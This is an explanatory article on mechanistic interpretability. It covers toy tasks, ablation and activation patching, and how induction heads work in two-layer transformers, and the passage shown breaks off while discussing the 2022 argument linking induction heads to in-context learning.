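# Toy tasks in mechanistic interpretability: what the study of induction heads established, and what a new toy problem needs to show

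## What a toy task is and how researchers look inside a transformer

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines mechanistic interpretability, a branch of artificial intelligence research, as the study of the internal computations that connect a neural network's inputs to its outputs. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Engineers design the training procedure that sets the weights, but nobody writes them by hand, and a trained network comes with no explanation of how it reaches its answers. Researchers can also study a network from outside, by comparing its inputs with its outputs.

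Large language models are too big to analyze completely, so much of the field's work starts with toy tasks. A toy task is a small task, with data the researcher fully controls, used to isolate one computation. One example is continuing a list of random words that has started to repeat. Researchers hope to find the whole computation on the small task and then check whether large models do the same thing. The best-known product of this approach is the induction head, a mechanism for continuing repeated patterns that researchers at the AI company Anthropic described in 2021.

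### What a transformer computes

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Different models split text differently. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) point out in *PatchLens* that Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary (often around 50,000) a probability of coming next. To write a sentence, it picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again.

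The model makes such a prediction at every position in the text, not only at the end, so a researcher can compare how well it predicts the 50th token of a document with how well it predicts the 500th.

Training lowers the loss, which measures how bad the model's predictions are. The loss on one token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, measured in nats. The loss is 0 nats if the model gave that token a probability of 1, 0.69 if it gave a probability of one half, and 10.8 if it spread its probability evenly over 50,000 tokens. A drop of 0.1 nats means the model gives the right token about 1.1 times the probability it gave before.

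Inside the network, each token starts as a vector, a list of numbers that is hundreds long in small models and can be tens of thousands long in large ones. Each layer reads from this vector and adds its result back. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector the residual stream. The final vector is the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers added. (A rescaling step complicates this slightly, and most analyses fold it into the neighbouring weights.) A last step turns the sum into a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and turns the logits into probabilities. Because the final vector is a sum, a researcher can ask what any one component contributed to it.

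Attention heads are the components that move information from earlier positions in a text to later ones. A head's output at position *i* is

$$\text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j$$

where $x_j$ is the residual stream at position *j*, $A_{ij}$ is the share of its attention that position *i* gives to position *j*, and $W_{OV}$ is a matrix of learned weights. The shares for each position add up to 1.

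The formula has two separate parts. The QK circuit (for "query" and "key") computes a score for each pair of positions from their two vectors, and a function called softmax turns the scores into shares of attention. The OV circuit (for "output" and "value") determines what the head copies from the positions it attends to.

Elhage and colleagues found that this division commonly caused visible errors in the one-layer models they examined. Suppose a head helps the model to complete both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". When the current word is "in" or "at", the QK circuit attends back to "keep", and the OV circuit raises the probability of both "mind" and "bay". Because the OV circuit works only from "keep" and has no access to the current word, the head must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely.

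The other main component is the multi-layer perceptron, or MLP layer, which works on each position separately. It expands the vector, applies a nonlinear function and projects the result back. Barez and colleagues describe attention as mostly routing and combining information across positions, while MLP layers often transform it and retrieve facts. MLP layers have been harder to interpret than attention. Elhage and colleagues left them out of most of their analysis, studying attention-only transformers with at most two layers when GPT-3 already had 96 layers, each with both components. They called this omission a major weakness of their work.

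### Circuits, ablation and patching

A transformer can be described as a graph, with heads and MLP layers as the nodes and the flow of information between them as the edges. A circuit is a part of that graph that carries out an identifiable computation. (The "QK circuit" and "OV circuit" of a single head are a looser use of the word.) In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced a circuit in GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads. They wanted to explain how the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Their circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 heads.

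To find out whether a behaviour depends on a component, researchers ablate the component, which means removing it and seeing what gets worse. The simplest method is to set the component's output to zero, but zero is an arbitrary value. Suppose a head's output along some direction always lies between 4 and 6, where 4 stands for "John" and 6 for "Mary". The later layers have adapted to values near 5. Setting the output to zero deletes the name, but it also gives the later layers a value that never occurred in training, and they may fail for that reason alone. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average, 5, which deletes the name but keeps the output in its usual range.

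Wang and colleagues got noisy results from zero ablation and switched to mean ablation. In experiments reported in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024), the reduced model also had to keep more components to perform well under zero ablation than under mean ablation. Mean ablation deletes only what varies among the texts averaged over, so the choice of texts matters. In the Mary-and-John sentences, one name always appears twice, so an average over them would preserve the information that a name is repeated, which is a large part of the solution. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over sentences with three unrelated names. Some researchers run both versions. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses zero ablation in its main experiments and mean ablation in a repeat.

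If an ablation changes little, the removed component may still matter, because other components can compensate for it. When Wang and colleagues removed the heads that copy the name, other heads that normally don't contribute to the task copied it instead. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, cite a measurement in which such backups replaced about 70% of the lost contribution, so the measured drop was only 30% of the original contribution.

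Activation patching replaces a component's output with the output it produced on a different prompt. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, the researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its internal activations. The researcher then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", but overwrites one activation, such as the output of one MLP layer, with the saved one. If the answer shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", that layer carries information about the landmark. The researcher repeats this for every layer. Both prompts are in English and concern a landmark's location, so patching leaves that shared information unchanged. Patching between the Colosseum prompt and an Italian version of it would instead locate where the model represents the language. Activation patching is therefore more selective than ablation, which disturbs everything a component carries at once.

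Copying an activation from a wrong-answer run into a right-answer run tests whether the component is necessary, while copying in the other direction tests whether it is sufficient. If an output needs both A and B, spoiling A alone breaks it, but restoring A alone does not repair it because B is still spoiled. If either A or B is enough, spoiling one has no effect, but restoring one repairs the output. An experimenter who patches in only one direction can therefore miss parts of a circuit. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) shows that patching one component at a time also leaves open whether a measured effect would hold once another component changes.

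### Two meanings of in-context learning

Language models use the text of the prompt to improve their predictions, without any change to their weights. Researchers call this in-context learning, but have used the term for two quantities.

One measure is few-shot accuracy, which is how often a model answers correctly when its prompt contains several solved examples of a task followed by a new one to solve. For example, the prompt might list English words with their French translations and end with a new English word. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) used 100 prompts for each of 19 tasks, and each prompt had ten solved examples and one query.

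The other comes from the loss. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, subtracted the loss on the 50th token of a text from the loss on the 500th, averaged over many texts, and called the result the in-context learning score. They admit the positions are somewhat arbitrary. The 500th token is near the end of the 512 their models could read, and by the 50th the language and type of document are usually clear. Yin and Steinhardt proposed the name token-loss difference, to distinguish the score from few-shot accuracy, and reversed the subtraction so that a higher number is better. A model with a loss of 3.0 nats at the 50th token and 2.6 at the 500th has a token-loss difference of 0.4.

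Few-shot accuracy measures how often a model answers correctly on constructed prompts. Token-loss difference is measured on ordinary documents, and it rises with anything that makes later text easier to predict, such as a recurring surname or an author's odd spelling. A model could learn to expect the surname without getting any better at a few-shot task such as translating French. Olsson and colleagues knew that token-loss difference doesn't isolate a particular behaviour, but they preferred it because it doesn't depend on anyone's choice of tasks, and they took it to correlate with task performance on average. That correlation may hold for models as a whole but not for a particular circuit, so a claim that a circuit "drives in-context learning" is hard to assess without knowing which measure the researchers used.

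### Simple data and simple networks

The term "toy model" comes from physics, where nature supplies the data and only the model can be simplified. In machine learning the researcher can simplify either. Ziming Liu, in *When I say "toy models", what do I mean?* (2026), sorts research by whether the data and the network are simple or complex, which gives four regimes:

| | Simple network | Complex network |
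|---|---|---|
| Simple data | Much of machine-learning theory, where proofs need strong assumptions | Controlled tasks given to realistic language models |
| Complex data | The approach of traditional science: propose a small model and see whether it fits | Mainstream AI |

Liu counts everything except the last cell as a toy model. The scheme is useful, but it doesn't separate the data a network was trained on from the data a researcher shows it afterwards. That distinction matters for interpretability because much of the evidence about large models comes from networks trained on ordinary text and then given an artificial prompt. It helps to distinguish three set-ups.

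In the most controlled toy tasks, a small network trains only on synthetic data. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) does this with the Mary-and-John task. It avoids natural language to remove confounding variables and make the core mechanism easier to find. The resulting circuit is small, and its specialised heads simply add up their outputs.

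A small network can also be trained on ordinary text, as Elhage and colleagues did with their one- and two-layer models. Such a network learns whatever patterns are in the text, and one that they read off the weights appeared to be a fragment of LaTeX, the typesetting language. The model in *Sparse Transformer* (2026) is an intermediate case. It has five layers and a residual stream of 256 numbers, and it was trained on TinyStories, a collection of very simple children's stories. The paper presents the model as a testbed where the ground truth is known, and states that a network of that size cannot represent abstract reasoning, world knowledge or long-range dependencies.

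The remaining set-up is a synthetic probe, an artificial input for a large model that is already trained. The standard probe for induction heads is a string of random tokens followed by the same string again. Yin and Steinhardt tested models of up to seven billion weights on 1,000 such sequences, each made of 50 random tokens and their repeat. Nothing in the training data helps a model predict a random string, so a model that does well on the second half must be using the first. The Mary-and-John sentences are also a probe. Wang and colleagues generated them from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability than the other name in 99.3% of 100,000 cases.

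### What the simplification buys

Toy tasks are useful mainly because researchers already know the mechanism that a method should find. Nobody knows the true mechanism in a large language model, so it is hard to tell whether a method for finding mechanisms works there. The Transmitter's *Not playing around*, a 2025 opinion essay, makes this case for neuroscience, where researchers test their analysis tools on artificial networks before applying them to brains. A tool that fails on a network of a few neurons is unlikely to work on one with a billion. In the essay's example, researchers used a network with a single hidden neuron to show that silencing one element at a time gives a wrong picture of how the network works. They devised a method that silences combinations of elements, and later applied it to a model with 56 billion parameters.

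Controlling the data lets researchers run experiments that real text does not allow. If they suspect that a circuit forms because the training data contain many repeats, they can train again with fewer repeats and everything else unchanged. Small networks need so little compute that researchers can run the experiment dozens of times, with different random starting points, to check that the result isn't a fluke of one run.

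Small size also lets researchers check every case. A task with two inputs of 100 possible values each has 10,000 possible input pairs, and a researcher can test the model on all of them. A model with 12 heads has 4,096 possible combinations of heads to remove, which is also few enough to test. GPT-2 small, a tiny model by current standards, has 144 heads and more than 10⁴³ combinations, far too many to test.

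Only a network trained on synthetic data offers all of these benefits. A network trained on ordinary text still takes little compute to retrain and its weights are still readable, but no one can list all its possible inputs or say in advance which algorithm it should have learned. With a synthetic probe, the researcher controls only the prompt, and the network is no easier to understand.

### From the small network to the large one

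Physicists have long made this trade. The Ising model began as a cartoon picture of magnets, according to a 2020 Quanta Magazine article. It treats a magnet as an array of arrows that point up or down, each influenced only by its neighbours. Real magnets are far messier, but the model reproduces the critical temperature above which a magnet loses its magnetism, and it is quantitatively accurate close to that temperature. The course notes *The Ising model* explain that this is because many measurable quantities near a critical point hardly depend on the details of the microscopic interactions. Physicists call this universality, and it is why the same model also describes fluids.

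Ernst Ising solved the one-dimensional version of the model, a chain of arrows, found no phase transition, and wrongly concluded that there would be none in higher dimensions either. According to *Origins of the Ising model* (2025), the physicist Hans Bethe showed that such a model does become ordered in two dimensions, though not in one. Ising's solution of the chain was correct, but the chain was too simple to have a phase transition. Similarly, Elhage and colleagues found induction heads only in transformers with at least two attention layers, so even a perfect understanding of one-layer models would not have revealed them.

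Interpretability researchers also have a universality hypothesis, which holds that networks trained separately on similar tasks end up with similar internals. Unlike the physicists' theory, it is a conjecture. Barez and colleagues find support for a weak form, in which the same algorithms and attention patterns recur across models, and much less support for a strong form, in which the internal representations also match. Neither form specifies which details of a real language model researchers can safely leave out.

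A finding that a small network does X needs further evidence before it can be extended to large models, and how much depends on what "large models do X" means. It may mean only that a large model contains a component that does X on a synthetic probe. It may instead mean that the component works by the same internal steps as in the small network, or that the model's behaviour on ordinary text depends on it. A test with repeated random tokens can establish that the component exists, but the model might still handle real prompts by some other route. Showing that behaviour depends on the component requires an intervention such as ablation, and the result then holds for the behaviour that the experimenters measured. Liu also reports a common objection that a toy result may reappear in a real model for entirely different reasons. His remedy is to move from the toy to the real case in small steps.

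The opposite inference, that large models do not do something because no small network does it, is worse. Even according to The Transmitter's essay, which favors tiny networks, some phenomena exist only at scale. For example, successive layers of deep vision networks seem to represent edges, then shapes, then whole objects.

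## How an induction head works in a two-layer model

The attention-only models of Elhage and colleagues had zero, one or two layers, typically with 12 heads per layer, and processed up to 2,048 tokens at a time. The equations for these models leave out biases (constants added at each step), which neighbouring weights can absorb.

Removing the MLP layers is a much larger simplification. These layers hold two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and many attention heads interact with them, so Elhage and colleagues expected their method to explain less than the remaining third of a normal model. But without MLP layers, the logits are a sum of terms once the attention shares are fixed, and a researcher can multiply out the weights and inspect each term separately.

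### Bigrams and skip-trigrams

A zero-layer model uses a matrix $W_E$ to turn the current token into a vector and a matrix $W_U$ to turn that vector directly into logits. Its output is $W_U W_E t_i$, where $t_i$ represents the token at position *i* as a list with a 1 in that token's place and 0 everywhere else. No information moves between positions, so the model can at best learn bigram statistics, or how likely each token is to follow the current one. For example, it can learn that "Obama" often follows "Barack".

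A single attention layer adds one term for each head *h*:

$$\text{logits}_i = W_U W_E\, t_i + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\, W_U W^h_{OV} W_E\, t_j$$

Each head's term links an earlier token, the current token and a predicted next token. Elhage and colleagues call such a triple a skip-trigram, because any amount of text can separate the earlier token from the other two. In one of their examples, the earlier token is "Israel", the current token is "K" and the prediction is "nes", as in Knesset, Israel's parliament.

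Most heads in these one-layer models use much of their capacity for copying. They attend to earlier tokens that could plausibly come next and raise the probability of those tokens. Some copying heads handle words that are tokenized differently with and without a preceding space. For example, "Ralph" is a single token after a space, but it splits into "R" and "alph" at the start of a paragraph. At "R", these heads attend back to the complete name and predict "alph".

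With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the table of a single head's copying effects has 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compared understanding the one-layer model to understanding a large database, where the algorithm is fully understood but nobody can hold all the contents in mind.

The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris later objected that a one-layer model is not equivalent to a set of skip-trigrams. His counterexample is a language with four possible texts, ACQT, ADQF, BCQF and BDQT, in which the model reads three letters and predicts the last. A skip-trigram can pair the Q with only one earlier letter, and whichever letter that is, the answer is T half the time and F half the time. Adding up the effects of two letters doesn't help either, because the answer depends on their combination.

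Yet one layer with two heads solves the task. If the text starts with B, the first head attends almost entirely to B and writes nothing. If the text starts with A, it attends to C or D, and writes T for C and F for D. The second head writes nothing if the text starts with A, and otherwise writes F for C and T for D. This works because a head's attention shares add up to 1, so attending to B takes attention away from C or D.

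A researcher on the Anthropic team accepted the example and described it as competition between skip-trigrams. The remaining disagreement is about what can be learned from the weights alone. Shlegeris imagined a head that suggests related nouns in news articles but stops doing so in computer code, where it attends to Python keywords instead. Someone reading the head's noun entries one at a time would not discover this change in behavior.

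Shlegeris is right about the mathematics, but how much it matters in trained models is less clear. He reported that people who checked found one-layer language models "somewhat but not excellently" described by bigrams and skip-trigrams. This simplification may also have misled later work. A commenter on *An OV coherent toy model of attention head superposition* suspected that it caused an error in another Anthropic toy study, whose team thought a task needed interference between many heads. Two heads can solve the task if one copies and the other does the opposite.

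### The two-head circuit

In a two-layer model, a head in the second layer can use what a first-layer head wrote into the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues found that their small two-layer models used this mainly for induction heads. If the current token is A, and an earlier A was followed by B, an induction head raises the probability of B as the next token.

In this example, a two-layer model receives the text A B C A and is about to predict the fifth token. In the first layer, the previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and copies that token into the current position's residual stream. The copy occupies separate directions from the position's own token. Position 2 now holds both B and a record that A came just before it.

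In the second layer, the induction head forms its query from the current token, A. It forms its keys from the records that the previous-token head left, so it is in effect comparing A with the predecessor of every token in the text. Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition, because the key of one head depends on the output of another. Suppose a match gives a score of 5 and everything else a score of 0:

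| Position | Token | Recorded predecessor | Score | Share of attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none | 0 | 0.007 |
| 2 | B | A | 5 | 0.980 |
| 3 | C | B | 0 | 0.007 |
| 4 | A | C | 0 | 0.007 |

Softmax raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total, so position 2 receives

$$\frac{e^5}{e^5 + 3} = \frac{148.4}{151.4} \approx 0.98$$

The OV circuit then copies the attended token into the prediction. Suppose it adds 12 to a token's logit at full attention. With an attention weight of 0.98, B's logit rises by 0.98 × 12, or about 11.8. If all 50,000 tokens had equal logits beforehand, the probability of B rises from 0.00002 to about 0.72, and the loss on B falls from 10.8 nats to 0.33.

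The head attends to position 2 because of the token before B. B itself affects only what the head copies, so the rule works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training.

The head can concentrate its attention more easily in this example because the text is short. In a text of 2,048 tokens, with one match and every other position at 0, a score of 5 would give B only about 7% of the attention. Restoring B's share to 98% would take a score of about 11.5. When nothing matches, the induction heads that Elhage and colleagues studied attend to a special token at the start of the text and have almost no effect on the prediction.

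A repeated token can also be followed by a different token each time. In A B A C A, both B and C follow an A, so if each had a score of 5, each would get about 49.5% of the attention. *'Recency bias' in an induction head*, a blog post about one two-layer model, found that the head slightly favoured the later match.

In algebra, the part of the score that matters is

$$\text{score}(i,j) \approx t_i^{\top}\, W\, t_{j-1}, \qquad W = W_E^{\top}\, W_{QK}^{\text{ind}}\, W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\, W_E$$

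where "ind" marks the weights of the induction head and "prev" those of the previous-token head. Reading the product from right to left, the model embeds the token at position *j* − 1, the previous-token head copies it to position *j*, and the induction head compares it with the current token. Elhage and colleagues write this term as $\text{Id} \otimes A^{h_{-1}} \otimes W$. $\text{Id}$, the identity, means that the query side stays where it is, and $A^{h_{-1}}$ means that the key side comes from one position back. The matrix $W$ has a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. For an induction head, its large entries should lie on the diagonal, where the two tokens are the same. The 5 in the example is one such entry.

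### Checking the weights

A matrix with 2.5 billion entries is too large to inspect by eye, so Elhage and colleagues used eigenvalues to summarize in a single number how strongly it copies. An eigenvector of a matrix $M$ is a vector $v$ that the matrix only scales, so that $Mv = \lambda v$, and the scaling factor $\lambda$ is its eigenvalue. For the full OV matrix $W_U W_{OV} W_E$, a positive eigenvalue means that some combination of tokens raises the logits of that same combination.

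With a vocabulary of two tokens, a head that adds 3 to the logit of the token it attends to has eigenvalues 3 and 3. A head that adds 3 to the other token's logit has eigenvalues 3 and −3. The sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their absolute values is 1 for the copying head and 0 for the swapping head. This ratio is near 0 for random matrices, because they have about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in the one-layer model were copying.

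The test can fail. Consider

$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 2.5 \\ -1.5 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The matrix's eigenvalues, 1.5 and 0.5, are both positive, but attending to the second token lowers that token's own logit by 1. Elhage and colleagues acknowledged such cases but treated positive eigenvalues as strong evidence of copying "on average", which agreed with their inspection of the matrices by hand.

We can use the same number to test the matching matrix $W$, where positive eigenvalues indicate that the head attends more to positions preceded by a copy of the current token. In the two-layer model, all the induction heads scored near the maximum on both matching and copying.

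This could be circular, because the team had picked these heads for their unusually strong K-composition. Elhage and colleagues answered that strong composition need not be positive, since a head could just as well use the previous-token record to avoid matches, and that selecting the heads this way did not require their OV matrices to copy.

A later correction complicates that answer, because a bug in the team's software had made the selection measure capture something close to the induction pattern itself rather than composition in general. The choice of heads was therefore less neutral than it had seemed, although the faulty measure still ignored signs and could not have distinguished matching from avoidance. The corrected figure also showed more composition than the original. Two of the induction heads also relied on another first-layer head, which attends to the last several tokens.

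Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested in its own two-layer models how much of an induction head's work the simple rule explains. Adam Scherlis reported the results in a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues. Redwood replaced a head's real attention with an idealised version and measured how much of the damage from ablating the head the replacement avoided. For the previous-token head, perfect previous-token attention avoided 99% of the damage. For the induction head, attending only to exact matches and to the start of the text avoided about 65%. Letting it also match on two preceding tokens avoided another 10%.

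That leaves about a quarter of the induction head's contribution unexplained, even in about the most favourable setting there is. *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* found something similar in another two-layer attention-only model. Causal scrubbing swaps activations that a hypothesis treats as interchangeable and checks whether the model still behaves the same way. The method could confirm which components and computations mattered, but it did not produce a fully specific explanation. The simple circuit is a good first approximation to a trained induction head, but it leaves out some of what the head does.

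### Why one layer is not enough

In a one-layer model, a head's attention score between two positions depends only on the tokens at those positions and on the positions themselves. Induction requires the score to depend on the token before the attended one, but a one-layer model has no earlier layer in which a head could copy information about that token to the attended position.

The right continuation of the text A B C D A is B, and the right continuation of C B A D A is D. The second, fourth and fifth tokens (B, D and A) are the same in both texts, so a one-layer head gives B and D the same scores in both and cannot favour B in the first and D in the second.

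This does not yet prove that a one-layer model must fail. Shlegeris's two heads switched off at the right moments to solve a problem that looked impossible, and a model with enough heads could cover many arrangements of tokens the same way. The question is how many heads it would need.

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, answered it with a lower bound on size. In their version of the task, the model must output, at every position, the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token, or a special symbol if there was none. (Other versions exist and need slightly different constructions, according to *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025).) Let *h* be the number of heads, *m* the dimension of the vectors and *p* the number of bits of precision. For a text of length *n*, a one-layer transformer that solves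 the task must satisfy

$$h\,m\,p = \Omega(n)$$

which means that its size has to grow at least in proportion to the length of the text. A two-layer transformer can manage with a fixed number of heads, a fixed dimension and precision that grows only with the logarithm of *n*.

The proof turns the transformer into a way of sending messages. Alice holds a string of *k* bits, and Bob holds a number that picks out one of them. Alice sends Bob one message without knowing his number, and Bob must then give the value of that bit. Her message must have at least *k* bits, because with fewer, two different strings would produce the same message.

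Alice and Bob now build a text together. Alice's bits fill every second position. Bob puts a question mark in front of the bit he wants and a 0 in front of each of the others. The text ends with another question mark. If Alice holds 1, 0, 1 and Bob wants the middle bit, the text is 0 1 ? 0 0 1 ?. The question mark appeared once earlier, followed by a 0, so a model that solves the induction task outputs 0, which is the bit Bob wanted.

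Bob can compute that output with a short message from Alice. A head's output is a weighted average over positions, and in a one-layer model the weight and content at each of Alice's positions depend only on her bit there, its position and the final question mark. Alice can therefore compute her share of the average in advance. For each head she sends Bob one averaged vector and its total weight, which takes about *mp* bits, or *hmp* for all the heads. She must send at least *k* bits, so *hmp* must be at least a constant fraction of *k*, and *k* is about half of *n*. The argument fails with a second layer, because the vectors at Alice's positions would by then contain information about Bob's tokens, and she could not compute her share alone.

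The theorem establishes less about trained models than its title suggests. For a text of 2,048 tokens, the proof requires the heads to carry only about 1,000 bits in total. Twelve heads that each pass on 64 numbers at 16 bits per number carry 12,288. The bound alone therefore does not explain why the one-layer models of Elhage and colleagues had no induction heads. It shows that induction is very inefficient in one layer, and training may not find the inefficient solutions.

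Training experiments also suggest that induction heads normally require at least two layers. Sanford and colleagues cite earlier work in which two-layer transformers learned the task and one-layer transformers were hard to train on it. *Attention with Markov* studied models trained on sequences in which each token depends only on the one before. Models with two or more layers consistently developed induction heads, while one-layer models could not and often got stuck predicting each token by its overall frequency. When Olsson and colleagues built the one-position shift into the keys, even one-layer models became much better at using context, which fits the idea that the shift is what they were missing.

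The bound assumes limited numerical precision, because a number with unlimited digits could hold an entire text. In *Lower bounds on transformers with infinite precision*, Kozachinskiy (2024) proved bounds without this assumption for two related tasks, but not for induction itself.

### A second mechanism in GPT-2

A model can also do induction without the previous-token circuit. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of a mechanism they call pointer arithmetic, which works with positions.

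In the sequence A B C A again, a head in an earlier layer attends from the second A to the matching token at position 1. It copies the position, rather than the token, into the residual stream at position 4. The induction head's query uses that position, shifted forward by one, to attend to B at position 2. The OV circuit then copies B as before. This is Q-composition because the earlier head's output affects the induction head's query but not its keys.

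A model can easily move a position forward if it represents positions as angles. For example, if position 1 is at 10 degrees on a circle, position 2 at 20 degrees, and so on, then rotating any point by 10 degrees gives the next position. A matrix of weights can perform this rotation. In a set of exercises in the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes its interpretability research, readers build this circuit by hand. One step is to stop the earlier head from attending to its own position, because the current token's closest match is itself.

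The models that Elhage and colleagues studied could not use pointer arithmetic in this way. GPT-2 adds position information to the residual stream, where a head can copy it elsewhere. The models in Elhage and colleagues' study used positions only to compute queries and keys, so their OV circuits had no position information to copy. Rotary position encoding, a popular alternative, has the same effect. *Induction heads illustrated*, a tutorial, adds that such models could in theory compute positions and then use pointer arithmetic, but its author knew of no evidence that any do.

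Both mechanisms end with the induction head attending to B and copying it, so its attention pattern alone does not distinguish them. In the previous-token circuit, the earlier head writes its output at B, before the repeat begins, whereas in pointer arithmetic the earlier head does its lookup at the second A. Corrupting the earlier head's output only at B would therefore break the previous-token circuit but not pointer arithmetic. A researcher who finds an induction head in a new model and assumes it relies on the two-layer circuit may look for the wrong kind of earlier head, at the wrong position.

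### The score on repeated random tokens

To test their account of what the heads do, Elhage and colleagues ran the two-layer model on random tokens, repeated three times. The induction heads attended where the theory predicted. Olsson and colleagues turned this check into a score that works on a model of any size. For a block of *L* random tokens followed by one repeat, the prefix-matching score of a head is

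$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{i=L+1}^{2L} A_{i,\; i-L+1}$$

The token at position *i* last occurred at position *i* − *L*, so the score is the head's average attention to the token just after that occurrence. A perfect induction head scores 1. With a block of 50 tokens, a head that spreads its attention evenly scores about 0.014.

Olsson and colleagues used blocks of 25 tokens, repeated four times, and averaged the scores over ten such texts. They left out the most and least common tokens. They also put a start token at the front, because without it some heads that match prefixes on real text score misleadingly low.

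This test uses random tokens because ordinary text would leave other explanations open. If a model predicts "Obama" after a second "Barack", it may have looked back at the first mention, or it may have learned the pair in training. A one-layer copying head might also attend to the earlier "Obama" because it is a plausible next word. Random tokens rule out learned pairs and plausible guesses. But if the repeated block is 25 tokens long, a head that always attends 24 positions back would look like a perfect induction head. Varying the block length would distinguish the two.

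A high prefix-matching score shows where a head attends, but not how it affects the output. Olsson and colleagues therefore also required an induction head to copy, meaning that its output must raise the logit of the token it attends to. Their copying score runs from −1 to 1. In a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters, one head had a prefix-matching score of 0.75 and a copying score of 0.89. Another had a higher prefix-matching score, 0.85, but a copying score of only 0.20. Olsson and colleagues guessed that later layers process that head's output before it affects the prediction.

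The score also does not measure what a head does on ordinary text. The Anthropic researcher who replied to Shlegeris believed that most induction heads mainly do induction, but based this on an informal look through many text samples. The probe misses the previous-token head too, which is half of the circuit. That head scores close to zero because it attends to the previous token rather than the position the score measures, yet the induction heads in the two-layer model cannot attend to the right token without it.

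## The 2022 case that induction heads drive in-context learning

The two-layer circuit explains how a very small network continues a repeated string. In March 2022, Olsson and colleagues argued that induction heads like the one in this circuit might account for most of the in-context learning in language models of any size. They studied 34 transformers, the largest with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters, and ran more than 50,000 ablations of attention heads. They measured in-context learning as the difference in loss between later and earlier tokens, so their evidence bears only indirectly on few-shot accuracy. They also trained each model only once, so they could not measure how much the results would vary between training runs.

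### The hypothesis and a new definition

In its literal form, an induction head continues [A][B] … [A] with [B]. That rule can't explain how a model uses an English sentence to predict its German translation. Olsson and colleagues therefore proposed that large models contain circuits with the same or a similar mechanism that complete a fuzzier pattern:

$$[A^*][B^*] \ldots [A] \rightarrow [B], \qquad A^* \approx A,\quad B^* \approx B$$

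For a fuzzy induction head, the tokens only have to be similar in the model's internal representation. Suppose a prompt contains "the largest temple", followed by a German translation that has reached "größte". The head would match "größte" with "largest", attend to the next English word, "temple", and promote "Tempel" as the next German word.

The full hypothesis is that such circuits carry out most in-context learning in large transformers. It sets no limit on how abstract the similarity may be. A head that matched a question about one country's capital with an earlier question about another's would also fit the hypothesis, which makes the fuzzy version hard to refute.

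Olsson and colleagues also redefined induction heads purely by behaviour, as any heads that show both prefix matching and copying on repeated random tokens. Elhage and colleagues had found theirs by analyzing weights, which is much harder in models with MLP layers. Olsson and colleagues concede that the earlier work was vague about the exact definition.

Researchers can apply this definition to a model of any size, but it no longer specifies how the head works, so heads that use pointer arithmetic also meet it. In the small attention-only models, Olsson and colleagues checked that their behavioural scores correlated well with measures taken from the weights, but they had no such check for the large models.

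### The phase change

Early in training, the token-loss difference is below 0.15 nats. It then climbs to about 0.4 nats in a narrow window and stays there until training ends. Olsson and colleagues put the window at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens, or 1–2% of the way through training for the large models, though their technical details give 1 to 3 billion for the small ones. Prefix-matching scores rise sharply in the same window. One-layer models are the exception, as they form no induction heads and their token-loss difference improves little.

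They called this window the phase change, and it is visible even in the ordinary training curve. The loss normally falls more and more slowly, but here it briefly falls faster. Since the curve averages over a huge number of tokens, a visible bump implies a widespread change in behaviour, whereas learning arithmetic would barely show. Before the phase change, the models' predictions largely stop improving after about the 50th token of a text, but after the phase change they keep improving beyond that point.

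Olsson and colleagues compared the models' predictions on the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* before and after the window. Most of the differences involved repeated text. The models became much better at completing "The Dursleys", a name that occurs several times. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first appearance of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. An induction head would make this mistake, so the example is stronger evidence than a general improvement would have been, though it comes from only one paragraph.

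Olsson and colleagues found no scheduled change in training that matched the window of the jump and might have caused it, and small models trained only on internet books went through the same transition. However, the learning rate was still rising over the first 1.5 billion tokens, which overlaps with the window in the small models. Neel Nanda, a co-author of the paper, later called the shared timing across models "somewhat overblown". *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List of My Favourite Mechanistic Interpretability Papers v2* (Nanda, 2024) reports preliminary experiments in which the timing seemed quite sensitive to the learning rate and to how the model encodes positions. Nanda still finds it fascinating that the timing doesn't depend on scale.

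Olsson and colleagues reported that more than 75% of the final token-loss difference appears in the window, though their rounded figures, 0.15 and 0.4, imply only that the share is at least about 62%. They gave several reasons not to credit all of that share to induction heads.

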